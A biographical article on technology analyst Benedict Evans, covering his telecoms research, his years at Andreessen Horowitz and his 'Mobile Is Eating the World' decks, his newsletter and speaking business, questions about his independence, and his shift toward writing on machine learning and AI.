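# Benedict Evans: from telecoms analyst to Andreessen Horowitz partner and independent analyst of AI

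## Telecoms and media analyst in London, 1999 to 2013

Benedict Evans is a British technology analyst who publishes a weekly newsletter and long slide presentations, which have been mainly about AI since 2023. People read him more for his arguments about who will use the technology, how often, and which companies will make money from it than for verdicts on the technology itself. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Evans argues that a chatbot has not changed people's lives if they use it only a couple of times a week.

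Evans read history at Cambridge and graduated in 1998. He told the broadcaster Barry Ritholtz in *Transcript*, a radio interview from Evans's later years in California, that he thinks of history as an analytic subject in which you get a pile of information and have to find something original to say about it. His first job was on an equity capital markets team, the part of an investment bank that sells companies' new shares to investors. In 1999 the team was bringing European technology companies to the stock market, and for about nine months he thought this would be a fun career. In the early spring of 2000, share prices began a fall that lasted about three years. In his account, Europe had three bubbles, in internet companies, mobile and fiber networks, which grew for separate reasons but burst together.

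Evans decided he would be better at research and became a sell-side analyst, researching listed companies for an investment bank's investor clients. He covered European mobile operators such as Orange and Vodafone. It is less certain which banks he worked for. Zonebourse's *Benedict Evans*, a profile on a French stock market site, connects him with WestLB Panmure and MF Global but gives no dates for either.

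Early in 2000 Evans titled a research note "Who owns the customer?", as he recalled some twenty years later in Mosaic Ventures' *Notes on newsletters*. This was a practical worry for mobile operators, because the operator sends the monthly bill but the customer may feel more attached to the maker of the phone, or to whoever supplies its software and services. Evans has since asked the same question about other industries. In *Notes on newsletters* he asked whether the reader of a paid newsletter published through Substack belongs to the writer or to Substack.

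He left banking because the work had stopped being fun and the jobs were disappearing. Merrill Lynch, he told Ritholtz, once had something like 50 telecoms analysts in Europe and later had fewer than half a dozen. He moved into strategy and business development, first at Orange, then at the British broadcaster Channel 4, then at the American media company NBC Universal, in the order given by the Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans*. According to Zonebourse, he left Orange at the end of 2006, Channel 4 at the end of 2007 and NBC Universal in November 2008. The first two dates are both 31 December, so they may be rounded, but the last fits his joke that he left NBC Universal in the week that shares in its parent, General Electric, fell by half. Inside these companies, there was a spreadsheet with all the numbers he had once tried to work out from published accounts, and he found that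 he now wanted to work out different things.

### Enders Analysis

Evans told Michael Chui in a 2022 McKinsey podcast, *Forward Thinking on tech and the unpredictability of prediction with Benedict Evans*, only that his next job was at "a boutique consultancy in London for a few years". Dated work suggests this was Enders Analysis, which sells subscription research on European media and telecoms. The Media Leader's trade press article *The battle for the e-reader market* attributes a report on ebooks to Evans at Enders, and the firm's site dates that report, *Apple, Amazon and digital reading*, to 14 September 2010. The site also lists him among the Enders people whom the *Financial Times* quoted in December 2010, and was still doing so in January 2014. He may also have had other clients, since Business Insider's *How Mobile Is Eating The World [SLIDE DECK]*, from November 2013, calls him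 "an analyst at Enders Analysis and a freelance consultant".

For his ebook report, for example, Evans had to estimate the size of the market because neither Amazon nor Apple published systematic figures. He put ebooks at perhaps 3 percent of the US consumer book market in 2009 and close to 10 percent in 2010. Amazon had sold three to five million Kindles in 33 months, while Apple had sold three million iPads in three months. Evans expected readers to split among tablets, e-readers and phones, which made control of the Kindle platform a key advantage for Amazon.

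A year later, in *The ebooks explosion*, Evans told publishers that their experiments with elaborate book apps were a way to avoid thinking about the rest of the business. Technology companies with little stake in publishing were coming between them and their readers. He had raised the same question about the operators in his 2000 note. His subjects at Enders ran well beyond books, and by June 2013 he was describing Google to the *Financial Times* as "a massive machine learning project", a remark that Enders Analysis (2013) reproduced.

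### The mobile operators

The example Evans returns to most comes from telecoms, the industry he started in. In 2000, at the top of the bubble, Europe's operators spent €110 billion within a few months on third-generation (3G) mobile spectrum. Evans wrote in his February 2016 essay *Mobile, smartphones and hindsight* that much of the reasoning behind those prices was based on the data services the new networks would carry.

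In September The Spectator (2000) described BT, France Telecom, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone as fighting over Europe's mobile internet, though nobody was quite sure it was worth winning because the first phones with internet access had been a disaster. By December the operators had lost more than $250 billion in market value since the British auction, according to Bain's *The 3G survival strategy* (2000).

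In 2001, when Orange was floating its shares, Evans attended a meeting for analysts where the company showed a film of its future services. No phone on sale outside Japan had a color screen at the time. Evans (2012) recalls in *The Future's Bright* that senior management believed everything in the film would happen and that Orange would do it. They even took out a banking licence. Almost all of it did happen, he wrote, but the operators "had little or nothing to do with it".

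For some years the operators ran what mobile internet there was. The trade site Mobile World Live describes Vodafone Live in Britain and i-mode in Japan as portals where subscribers could get ringtones, wallpapers, music and games, and where the operator controlled what they saw. This worked in Japan. In 2001 Evans acquired an iPod and two Japanese phones, one with a camera and the other with an app store and built-in payment. He now calls the Japanese model a "bridge solution", good enough until the lasting answer worked. In Europe the first 3G phones "that weren't bricks" arrived only in 2005. The iPhone followed two years later, and faster data connections made the ordinary internet usable on a phone. The operators "had high hopes until 2007 or 2008", the London School of Economics researcher Patrik Karrberg told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by the blog Asymco (2010). After that, he said,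 they gave up the idea of controlling the entry point.

Evans does not claim to have foreseen this. As an analyst in 2001, he talked about operating systems and customer ownership. He also showed people his iPod to argue that a company would not always need to have helped invent GSM, the second-generation network standard, to make a phone, but he did not buy Apple shares. Investors kept asking him for the "killer app" of 3G, the one use that would justify the cost. It turned out to be having the internet in your pocket, and he thinks they were asking the wrong question.

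In the 2016 essay he wrote out the forecast that would have been right in 2001, and asked how many people he would have convinced with it. The devices would take a decade to reach the mass market. Then billions of people would do everything shown in the concept videos, on phones that were real computers and over the open internet. Among the device makers, only Samsung, then second-tier, and Apple, a "has-been" computer company that had just launched an expensive music player, would earn much from it. The operators, who had paid for the spectrum and built the networks, would earn nothing from it.

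So a forecast can be mostly right and still miss where the money goes. Evans told Ritholtz that one could have guessed 80 or 90 percent of what happened. Someone in 2000 might have reasoned that everybody would carry a phone with a proper operating system and open internet access, and that the operators would therefore lose, but would still have named Microsoft and Nokia as the winners. This warning is sound but hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which 10 or 20 percent is wrong. History does not settle it either. Evans reminded Chui that people who remembered Windows beating the Mac had expected Apple to lose with the iPhone too.

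In *Mobile water companies*, published in May 2013, Evans explained why the operators lost by comparing them to a municipal water company that tries to sell bottled water. The company looks at Evian and Fiji and decides that it ought to own the bottled water business, since it already has the water, the trucks, the customers and a trusted brand. It hires McKinsey to write the plan and Wolff Olins to design the brand. Two or three years later its bottles reach the supermarket, next to 40 other brands, and before long the executives leave and everyone forgets the project. Bottled water had looked closely related to the company's existing business, but none of its skills were useful there.

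Evans argued that the operators, too, had lost the things only they could offer, one at a time. GPS replaced them for location, iTunes and Google for payments, and social networks for identity. He thought operator billing still had a place in emerging markets and phone numbers still helped to identify people. Even the operators' trusted brands counted for less. In August 2011, while choosing a voicemail app for his iPhone, Evans noticed that one belonged to France Telecom, Orange's parent, and wondered whether this made him less confident in it, since a big telecoms group might suddenly close it for its own reasons.

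That left the operators selling connectivity, with no share in what people did with it. Connectivity is close to being a commodity, a product that buyers see as the same from every seller, so that sellers compete on price. A web page looks the same over Vodafone as over Orange. In the first quarter of 2013, British mobile revenue was 4.3 percent lower than a year earlier, by Enders's figures, even though smartphone use was growing. Price competition was one cause, and cuts to the regulated fees that operators charge for connecting each other's calls were another. But the operators, like water companies, still had a very large business. In Quartz's *Benedict Evans wants you to know that Google is a tiny company*, an article from about 2015, Evans put the yearly revenue of mobile telecoms at $1.2 trillion, ten times that of all online advertising.

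Evans sees the episode as part of a longer pattern of platform shifts, in which the technology industry moves to a new base every 10 to 15 years. His examples are mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. The operators had imagined new services on the existing base, where they decided what a phone could do. With smartphones, Apple and Google decided that, and customers became tied to the two companies' software instead.

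The established phone makers also missed the shift, and for a while their own sales figures misled them. Sales of BlackBerrys and Nokia smartphones grew strongly for more than two years after Apple announced the iPhone, so managers at both companies could point to that growth when told they had a strategic problem. Evans compares them to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but not yet started to fall.

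### The blog and Twitter

The water company appeared on the blog Evans had begun while he was a consultant. By September 2010 he was posting about Nokia and Apple, and by the end of the year about ebooks and newspaper paywalls. He told Ritholtz that plenty of people knew what he knew but were badly placed to say it. A bank's analyst could have written the same posts, but he was writing for investors who wanted to know whether to buy, sell or hold. A senior person at Apple was not used to writing and could not publish anyway. Someone at McKinsey was not allowed to say that something would not work. Evans had trained as an analyst and done strategy inside companies, and he was free to publish his opinion.

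Some of the material Evans published came from Enders. The firm's reports were for subscribers, so in 2011 he told his blog's readers that he could not paste in its ebook research, then gave them the summary and what he called the killer chart. *Platform Wars*, a set of slides on Apple, Android, Samsung and Facebook that he released in September 2012, condensed a much longer report for the firm's clients.

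For two or three years, hardly anyone read Evans's blog. He remembers it getting about 100 page views a month, then a couple of thousand a day during 2013. Business Insider gave a higher figure for that November, over 100,000 readers a month. By either figure, the audience had grown several hundredfold, and it included influential people in the industry. The entrepreneur Ian Hogarth had met Evans for breakfast when the blog was new, and was entertained by the weekly summaries in which Evans reported how many readers he had gained. In *What should Benedict Evans' business model be?*, Hogarth wondered how anyone could make a living from insight he gave away. He considered a paywall, books and events, paid advice to companies, or a share of the profits at a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young private companies.

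Twitter helped with the last of these. In the Quartz article, Evans compared it to an industry event where a junior person stands at the edge of a circle of important people and speaks up if he can think of something interesting. On Twitter, he said, "you can just stand there for six months". He often posted charts that he built from companies' public filings. Quite a few people at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm in California, were following him before he asked for a job there. Frank Chen, the partner who hired him, said they were amazed at how much he could work out from so far away, without special access to the companies. Evans started his newsletter in 2013 and, that November, released a presentation on mobile that spread widely. On 18 January 2014 he announced that he would join Andreessen Horowitz the following month.

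## Andreessen Horowitz and "Mobile Is Eating the World", 2014 to 2019

A venture capital firm raises a fund from large investors, called limited partners, to buy stakes in young companies. If a few of those companies grow very large, the firm sells its shares after some years, pays the limited partners and keeps part of the profit. Andreessen Horowitz is usually shortened to a16z because its name has sixteen letters between the first "A" and the final "z". In *Tomorrow's Advance Man*, a New Yorker profile of co-founder Marc Andreessen, Friend (2015) called it the "newest and most unusual firm" on Sand Hill Road, the Menlo Park street where many of the best-known investors have their offices.

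Evans told Ritholtz that San Francisco was the obvious place to go into venture capital, and that a16z was near the top of his list because it seemed likely to value someone who explained things in public. He got a couple of introductions, described what he did and asked whether it would be useful, and the firm more or less said yes. Evans wrote in his January announcement that he would keep analyzing the industry in public while helping the firm to "find, understand and support" good ideas and companies.

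Andreessen had given Frank Chen, who hired Evans, the job of "knowing everything". Chen wondered what would happen if Evans had a "fly-on-the-wall seat" at the most interesting conversations in Silicon Valley. "That's essentially the experiment we're running," he told Quartz. Founders looking for money tell a venture firm a great deal about their markets, and a16z kept what it heard in a searchable archive. Chen wanted to combine this information into a story about where technology was going, for both the firm and the public, and he called Evans a key part of that.

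So the job was part research and part publicity. Newcomer's *The Unauthorized Story of Andreessen Horowitz* quotes Evans's joke that "A16Z is a media company that monetizes through VC."

Evans's role in investing is harder to establish. His title was partner, but Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Mobile is eating the world*, put the word in quotation marks and noted that they were Evans's own. When Friend watched a founder pitch, the audience was the firm's deal team and its seven general partners, the senior group. The firm's page for a June 2015 podcast, *The Rise of the Quasi-IPO* (Bender, Evans and Kupor, 2015), billed Evans as "mobile analyst", next to a managing partner. None of these accounts credits him with choosing a company. Hogarth, who had once wondered how Evans could make a living, was curious how his share of a16z compared with the other partners', since that would have shown how much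 insight was worth.

### Returns in venture capital

Evans had to drop the sell-side analyst's habit of asking whether a company's profits will be a little better or worse than its share price implies. He told Ritholtz in 2018 that about half of a venture firm's deals return less than the firm put in, "and that's the plan". About 5 percent return more than ten times the investment, and the whole fund returns roughly three times its money over ten years. That is between 11 and 12 percent a year if all the money goes in at the start and comes out at the end.

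The figures fit data that Horsley Bridge, one of a16z's limited partners, had shared with the firm on about 7,000 investments from 1985 to 2014. Evans wrote in *In praise of failure* that around half lost money, while 6 percent returned at least ten times the stake and produced 60 percent of all returns. If a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and wants $300 million back, a single company supplying 60 percent of that has to return $180 million, or 36 times the stake. In the Horsley Bridge data, the big winners of funds that made three to five times their money returned 26.7 times the stake on average, and those of still better funds returned 64.3 times. The best funds also had more losing deals than other funds.

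An investor can lose only the stake, but turning down a startup can mean missing a gain many times as large. Evans concluded that the useful question about a startup is what it would be if it worked. There are always good reasons why it might not, since an idea without them would already have attracted everyone else. He thought forecasting the cash flows of "two people with a PowerPoint" was self-deception. If a $50 million fund owns a good part of a company, it makes little difference whether that company ends up worth $40 billion or $60 billion.

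This way of thinking depends on holding many stakes. Evans pointed out that a founder normally has only one and gives years to it. The same is true of anyone who makes one large bet because an investor described what might happen if it worked.

### The deck and its argument

Evans created the presentation "Mobile Is Eating the World" before he joined a16z. The title plays on Andreessen's slogan that software is eating the world. Evans posted the slides on 17 May 2013 for a talk in New York later that month (Evans, 2013, *Mobile is eating the world*). By the autumn, a summer version had drawn about 350,000 views, and a new one had drawn 200,000 in three weeks, according to Evans (2013) in *Mobile is eating the world, autumn 2013 edition*. He based an hour-long talk for clients on that edition. At a16z he cut the talk to 13 minutes for the firm's Tech Summit in October 2014, then lengthened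 it to 25 minutes in June 2015 and 32 in December 2016.

Evans started from the number of users in October 2014, when three billion people were online and two billion had smartphones, according to a summary of the talk on the news site MacSurfer. One chart compared quarterly sales of PCs with those of Apple and Android devices. Evans expected two to three times as many smartphones as PCs by 2020. Because a phone also has a camera, location and other sensors, and its owner carries it everywhere, he multiplied again for the extra uses and estimated an opportunity ten times as large. He repeated the tenfold figure, with a "perhaps", in a16z's *16 Mobile Theses* in December 2015. Later counts can test his forecast of smartphone numbers, but not his judgment of how useful a phone is.

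Evans argued that scale attracts investment, because each new generation of technology is so much larger than the last that hardware makers, software developers and founders all move to it. Smartphones and tablets already made up nearly half of the world's consumer electronics business. One of his charts showed that the new iPhone's processor had 625 times as many transistors as a 1995 Pentium, and that Apple sold 25 times as many transistors in one launch weekend as all the PCs on Earth contained in 1995. Americans spent more time in mobile apps than on the entire web.

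The deck then turns to new companies. A typical startup in 2000 raised $10 million, employed 100 people and reached a million users. By 2014, a16z was seeing startups that raised $1 million, employed ten people and reached ten million users. Funding per user had fallen from $10 to 10 cents. These are round numbers from a firm that mostly meets promising companies, so they are better evidence of what had become possible than of how the average startup did.

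Evans (2014) concluded in *Mobile Is Eating the World, 2014 (slides only)* that "technology is now outgrowing the tech industry". He explained to Quartz that McDonald's and Walmart could not exist without trucking, but they are not trucking companies. Similarly, he did not count Uber or Amazon as technology companies, because they used technology to build a different sort of business, in taxis or in shops. This is the most important part of the argument for an investor, because if startups can compete for what people spend on transport, travel and shopping, the size of the old technology industry no longer limits what they might be worth.

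By the end of 2016, Evans thought the argument over phones was finished. *Mobile Is Eating the World, 2016* (Evans, 2016) moved from the questions "Will this work?" and "Who will win?" to "What can we build with this?" Adoption of a technology tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, and smartphones were nearing the flat part. He later compared this to a building site in Manhattan, where workers seem to do nothing for months, then put up 15 stories of steel over a weekend, then fit the facade, which is boring again. He retired the title and turned to other subjects, including machine learning.

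### The forecasts for 2020

In the 2014 talk Evans predicted that by 2020 four billion people would be online, all of them with smartphones, and that 80 percent of the world's adults would own one. The first forecast was very good. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2021* (2021), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, found that just over four billion people, 51 percent of the world, were using mobile internet at the end of 2020. That number is close to the number of smartphone owners, but not identical. *Benedict Evans 2020* (McLellan, 2020) quotes Evans's summary of his January 2020 deck, which starts from the figure that "four billion people have a smartphone".

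The forecast about adults was somewhat high. Virgin Media Business' *Mobile ate the world* gives the 2016 deck's figure for the population over 14 as 5.5 billion. Four billion users is 73 percent of that, and the true share must have been lower, because the population had grown by 2020 and some users were children.

A later forecast was less accurate. According to the blogger brunojpsoares (2016), in *Why Mobile Technology is "Eating the World"*, the spring 2016 deck predicted that five billion people would have a smartphone by 2020, which was about a billion too high. Mobile internet users had reached only 4.8 billion by the end of 2025, according to GSMA Intelligence's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2026*. The December 2016 version described heading "towards 5 billion" but gave no date. Evans was right each time that the number would rise, but he raised his forecast just as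 growth was starting to slow, a change he has said is hard to spot while growth is still fast.

### Google beside the operators

Around 2015 people in Silicon Valley were saying that Google would build a telecoms business. Evans thought they had no idea of the scale. He told Quartz that mobile operators' capital spending, on networks and other long-lived assets, was about $220 billion a year, and that "in that context, Google is small company". In the same conversation he put worldwide online advertising revenue at about $120 billion. Even if Google had taken all of that and spent it on nothing else, it could have paid for only a little more than half of the operators' capital spending.

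Eleven years later, the gap between Google's capital spending and that of the mobile operators has nearly closed. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans capital spending of up to $205 billion for 2026, Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The operators' spending has not kept pace. In 2021 the GSMA expected them to invest $900 billion in their networks over the period to 2025, according to Brand Spur's *Mobile Technologies, Services Generate $4.4T in 2020, Adds 5.1% to Global GDP* (2021). That averages $180 billion a year over five years, less than the upper end of Alphabet's plan for 2026.

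None of this makes Evans wrong about 2015. A dollar buys less now than it did then, and Alphabet is spending on AI, so it has not become the telecoms company people were predicting. But his remark described one moment and was easy to mistake for a lasting fact about the two industries. Capital spending also doesn't reliably show who earns the money, as the operators had already found out.

### The firm's interest in the argument

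Quartz inferred from the deck that if technology was moving into every industry, the enormous valuations of "unicorns", private startups worth over $1 billion, were no longer the sign of a bubble. That conclusion suited a16z well, since the firm owned stakes in many unicorns, including Airbnb, Lyft, Pinterest and Slack.

In June 2015 about 100 institutional investors came to a16z's annual meeting at a hotel near its offices. Scott Kupor, the chief operating officer, presented slides arguing that there was no bubble, and Evans presented the new version of his deck (*Presentation: Mobile is eating the world*). Evans had also worked on Kupor's slides, which the firm published as *U.S. Tech Funding* (Bender, Kupor and Evans, 2015). They compared $48 billion of venture and stock market funding in 2014 with $71 billion in 1999, and technology shares at 16 times expected earnings with 39 times at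 the earlier peak. The page introducing the slides states that this time is different and that "one big reason is mobile".

Primack (2015), in *Andreessen Horowitz: Why we're not in the next tech bubble*, reported the meeting for Fortune and was not persuaded. He argued that listed technology shares looked cheap partly because so few unicorns had listed, so the public market had never tested their prices. And if private investors were now getting the gains that used to go to the public, they were also taking the risk that had caused the public heavy losses in 2000. Nick Bilton, writing more bluntly in Vanity Fair, said the presentation "seemed to have an ulterior motive" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Don't Say "Bubble"*).

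Evans came closest to replying in a short post, *US tech funding*. He wrote that it was easy to show that 2015 bore little resemblance to 1999 or 2000, but that "it's always different", and the interesting question was what was going on now. This answers people who expected the dotcom crash to repeat itself, but it does not address his employer's interest in the matter.

A better defense is that Evans was giving the talk months before a16z paid him, and that its main figures came from sources anyone could check. The argument is weakest where it moves from the size of a market to the price of a company. The best evidence against that step is his own story about 3G, in which the operators were right about demand and still overpaid.

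a16z had also invested in Facebook, and in 2018 Ritholtz asked Evans about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained tens of millions of Facebook profiles through an app. Evans compared the episode to the viruses that once spread through Microsoft Word. Microsoft had let documents run small programs, read an address book and send email. Each feature had a sensible purpose and was described in the manual, but then somebody combined the three. Evans said critics had wanted Facebook to be open to outside developers and would have called it evil for refusing. This was a generous reading of a company in which his firm had invested, though he added that Facebook had been pushing at the limits of what it could do for 15 years.

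## Independent analyst since 2020: newsletter, talks and clients

Evans spent six years at a16z, which paid him to explain technology in public. He left at the end of 2019 and moved back to London at the start of 2020 "to do my own thing", as he told Chui. Since then he has earned his living from readers, sponsors and companies that hire him to speak.

Evans continued to work in venture capital. In September 2020, he said in Applico's interview *Benedict Evans on The Next Phase of Tech Geopolitics and Regulation* that he was spending some time as a venture partner at Mosaic Ventures in London and a little at Entrepreneur First. A venture partner usually works part-time for an investment firm without running it. Entrepreneur First, unusually for an investor, backs people before they have a co-founder or a company. According to its announcement, in India Education Diary's *Talent investor,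 Entrepreneur First moves from strength to strength globally*, Evans would work on strategy and take part in its investment committee, where he had already joined meetings about a group of Indian startups. This was a more direct role in choosing investments than anyone has credited him with at Andreessen Horowitz.

Evans is probably still a venture partner at Mosaic Ventures, at least in name. The firm's team page, *People*, still listed him as one in June 2026. By autumn 2025, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organization charts, described his roles at Mosaic and Entrepreneur First in the past tense, but its heading still called him a venture partner at Mosaic. The Entrepreneur First role has probably ended, though it is unclear when. F4 Fund's directory of Entrepreneur First's investment team did not include him in August 2026.

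Evans also moved from London to New York at some point between spring 2021 and autumn 2025. A speaker page from the television company Everyone TV placed him in London at the earlier date, and The Org gave his location as New York by the later one. Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (February 2026) and the writer Ian Leslie's *How To Think About AI and Jobs* also describe him as based in New York.

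### The newsletter's readers

Evans sent his first newsletter at the start of 2013, about a year before he joined a16z, and took the mailing list with him when he left. Later subscriber counts come from interviews, event pages and his website, where the home page, *What matters in tech?*, has the latest figure. The most informative interview is The Network State Podcast's *Benedict Evans on decades of disruption* (2025), in which his former a16z colleague Balaji Srinivasan asked him about the business.

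| Date | Subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 24,000 | Elmer-DeWitt |
| September 2020 | 150,000 | Applico |
| Spring 2021 | more than 160,000 | Everyone TV |
| February 2022 | about 170,000 | Chui |
| July 2025 | about 175,000 | The Network State Podcast |
| July 2026 | close to 200,000 | Evans |

In a 2020 interview, Evans said that his newsletter list seemed to have grown in a straight line, and that its size gave him imposter syndrome every time he pressed send. The list gained about 1,800 readers a month from late 2014 to that interview. It gained only about 120 a month between early 2022 and mid-2025, then close to 25,000 in a single year. These figures are rounded, and old ones tend to stay in use, so the slowdown and recovery may not be real. *Presentations*, a page of his site updated in November 2026, gives his readership as both "over 150,000" and "close to 200,000".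 If the recovery is real, interest in AI would be an obvious explanation.

### Subscriptions and sponsors

The newsletter has a free edition and a premium edition, which costs $150 a year. Evans says in *Benedict's Newsletter* that premium subscribers get their edition on Sunday evening, with analysis of the week's main stories, an exclusive column and an archive of over 600 issues. The free edition arrives on Tuesday, according to Rostr's directory entry, also titled *Benedict's Newsletter*.

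The paid edition had probably begun by 2021. It did not come up when Evans discussed the newsletter with Applico in September 2020. In *Notes on newsletters*, an essay for Mosaic's site, he mentions that he uses Memberful, a service for charging members. He also says that his free list took eight years to build, which dates the essay to about 2021.

Evans does not publish the number of paying readers. If 1 percent of 200,000 readers paid, those 2,000 people would bring in $300,000 a year. The real share could be well above or below 1 percent, so this is an illustration of scale, not an estimate of his income.

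The same illustration helps to explain why Evans has stayed off Substack, the best-known newsletter platform. At the rates in his essay, Memberful would take 5 percent of the $300,000, or $15,000, while Substack would take 10 percent, or $30,000, before card charges. Substack would therefore have to bring him about 110 extra paying readers for every 2,000 to match what he would keep with Memberful. It might do so because, unlike Memberful, it recommends newsletters to its existing users. A writer starting from nothing may find 10 percent cheap, but Evans already had readers.

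Another of his objections, he told Srinivasan, is that a platform that supplies a writer's audience also decides who sees the writing. Evans still runs the newsletter on what he called an "old cobble together stack" of Mailchimp for email, Memberful for payments and Squarespace for the website. He has never been sure that moving it is worth the week or so it would take.

Sponsors are the newsletter's other source of income. Evans's sponsorship page lists Google, Nasdaq, McKinsey, Notion and Atlassian among past sponsors but gives no prices. He reports that about half of subscribers open each issue and that a sponsor typically gets 2,000 to 3,000 clicks. That is 1 to 1.5 percent of the list, so the page's "5-6% click rate" presumably covers every link in an issue. Open rates are imprecise, since some mail programs load an email's images whether or not anyone reads it, and that counts as an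 open.

Evans's main selling point to sponsors is who his readers are. He counts more than 600 founders and chief executives and more than 700 people at or near vice-president level. Together they make up less than 1 percent of the mailing list, but they are expensive to reach.

### Why he combines several sources of income

Around the time a16z hired Evans, Hogarth listed the ways someone like Evans might get paid. He had hoped Evans would build a standalone business out of insight and advice, which he called a possible "unbundling of VC". His example of the existing bundle was the investor Fred Wilson, who gave his blog away and took payment for everything else in startup shares. Hogarth still suspected that joining a16z was Evans's best move.

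Since 2020 Evans has built something close to what Hogarth had in mind, combining several items on the list. He charges some readers for extra material and companies for his time in person. He has also worked with startups through Mosaic and Entrepreneur First, though whether he was paid in salary, shares or a cut of profits is not public. Hogarth also suggested a product built around the community of readers, which Evans does not appear to have tried.

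Hogarth's list did not include advertising, possibly because, as *Notes on newsletters* explains, one person can rarely write enough to attract the traffic that web advertising needs. Evans allowed an exception for a very specific, high-value niche, and a mailing list full of executives in technology, media and finance looks like one.

Evans used to think that no single blogger could write enough to justify a subscription of $5 or $10 a month when *The Economist* cost much the same. Email seems to have changed this, because readers receive an issue every week that they can keep, and don't have to remember to visit a blog. It also helps that a newsletter about the week's events does not need a big original idea each time. Evans charges $12.50 a month, a little more than the prices he once doubted, but far less than the specialist analysts who sell research to a few hundred clients for thousands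 of dollars a month.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, started at about the same time as Evans but charged readers directly and published several times a week. The two businesses have since grown more alike. Evans added a paid edition to his large free mailing list, and in October 2026 Thompson (2026) announced in *Presented by Stripe* that the payments company Stripe would sponsor Stratechery.

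It would be hard to copy Evans now. He compared the history professor earning $1 million a year on Substack to the developer who made a fortune by putting a Tetris clone in Apple's app store in 2008. The first people to offer something good in an empty channel can get rich before it fills up. He also pointed out that many of Substack's stars had drawn a salary elsewhere while they built their audiences. Evans had done the same, as a16z employed him for most of the eight years in which his mailing list grew to 150,000.

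### Talks and podcasts

Speaking takes up most of his time. In July 2025, when he and Srinivasan were both in Singapore for an AI conference, Srinivasan put Evans's work at about a quarter newsletter and three quarters conferences and speaking, and Evans did not correct him. Evans contributed to the government's Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, and he presented his latest deck at Slush, a startup event in Helsinki, in November 2026.

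Many of the talks are for single companies. In *Presentations* he names 14 clients of "the last few years". Four are in telecoms, the industry in which he started (Vodafone, Verizon, Deutsche Telekom and AT&T), and two are the technology companies Amazon and Alphabet. The other eight are the insurers Swiss Re and Axa, the media groups Warner Media and Bertelsmann, LVMH and L'Oréal in luxury goods and cosmetics, the stock exchange company Nasdaq, and Hitachi. Most of these eight are large businesses that buy technology and want to know how it will affect them. London Speaker Bureau, which takes bookings for him, also lists Visa. Some of this work must be fairly old, because Warner Media ceased to be a separate company in 2022. Swiss Re's *Benedict Evans Independent Analyst* describes him as someone who helps leaders "navigate rapid innovation and uncertainty".

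Evans does not publish his speaking fee. The booking agency AAE Speakers estimates it at $20,000 to $30,000 per talk, in person or online. Such estimates can be well off, but if this one is roughly right, 10 to 15 talks would bring in as much, before any commission, as a year of subscriptions from 1 percent of his readers.

The decks connect the two halves of the business because they advertise his talks. Anyone can download them free from his site, while a company that books him hears the argument in person and can ask questions. He used to make one deck a year and now makes two because, he told Thompson, "stuff is changing so fast".

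The talks also bring him material, as the meetings with founders did at a16z. After one talk, a woman who had just retired from a big accounting firm told him about her first job, in the 1980s. To check that a company's subsidiaries agreed on what they owed each other, her team covered the floor of an empty meeting room with graph paper and spent three months filling it in. Evans told Thompson the story and added that there are more auditors now than there were then.

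He has appeared on podcasts at each stage of this career. In 2013 he was recording a weekly one, Cubed, with Thompson and the analyst Ben Bajarin (Evans, 2013, *Podcast*), and at a16z he appeared on the firm's own. Since 2020 he has made *Another Podcast* with Toni Cowan-Brown, who works on technology, policy and politics. They describe it as "honest and unfiltered" and say it is not over-edited. Play Podcasts lists 97 episodes, including 27 in 2022 but only three in the first part of 2026. He also returned to a16z as a guest in the December 2025 episode *AI Eats the World* (2025).

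### His independence

Evans no longer speaks for an investor as he did at a16z, though Mosaic publishes some of his essays and would benefit if readers thought well of startups. He has a newer conflict of interest because he analyzes companies that have paid him. Alphabet and Amazon have hired him to speak, and Alphabet's subsidiary Google has sponsored his newsletter.

The amounts are probably too small to buy an opinion. If the agency's estimate is right, no single talk can matter much to someone who also has subscribers, sponsors and a dozen other corporate clients. Most of those clients, such as insurers and makers of cosmetics, have no reason to want flattery of Google and are better off if he is right. A subtler risk, which outsiders can't measure, is that a speaker depends on being asked back, and large companies may prefer someone who finds their situation interesting to someone who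 thinks they are doomed.

On his website, Evans lists companies he has given talks for and some of the newsletter's past sponsors. The sponsor list is incomplete, ending with "many more", and neither list gives dates or amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether Google was paying him when he wrote about it. A bank generally has to disclose in a research note that it has done business with the company it covers, but a newsletter that does not recommend shares does not have to make such a disclosure.

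His published remarks give little sign that he spares his clients. He told Thompson in February 2026 that if you ask Amazon or Google for a new winter coat, neither will give you "any remotely personalized answer". The criticism is mild, but it concerns shopping and search, the main businesses of two companies that have paid him. One part of the same interview is headed "The OpenAI Cargo Cult". OpenAI is a rival of Google and is not on his client list, but a simpler explanation for the criticism is that he thinks OpenAI's position is weak, and he has given his reasons.

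## How his work turned to AI

Evans was writing about machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, several years before ChatGPT. In 2018 he listed it among the questions that came after mobile. He divided his attention between machine learning, crypto, virtual reality and e-commerce until large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, took "all of the oxygen in tech", as Evans (2025) put it in his newsletter of 1 June. The change shows in the titles of the presentations on his website, where AI appears in all six since 2023 but in none of the nine up to 2022.

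### Machine learning at Andreessen Horowitz

In *Learning machine learning* (March 2016), Evans suggested that AI might transform the industry as mobile and open source software had. He pointed to progress on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs for testing image recognition, and to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. He also complained that people were shouting "AI!" the way they had once shouted "open!", and he wanted more context.

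In *Ways to think about machine learning*, Evans (2018) compared machine learning with relational databases. Before these appeared in the late 1970s, a company generally needed a custom engineering project to list all customers who had bought one product and lived in one city. Relational databases made such questions routine. Oracle grew by selling the databases, but SAP and many other companies built businesses on top of them, and nobody dismissed Salesforce on the grounds that Oracle had all the databases.

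Evans expected machine learning to spread in the same way because data is specific to its use. More handwriting data improves a handwriting recognizer but doesn't help a system that predicts failures in gas turbines. So he saw little reason for one company to win everything. He wrote that people in the 1950s had imagined humanoid robots doing the housework but got washing machines, which do one job well without understanding what clothes are.

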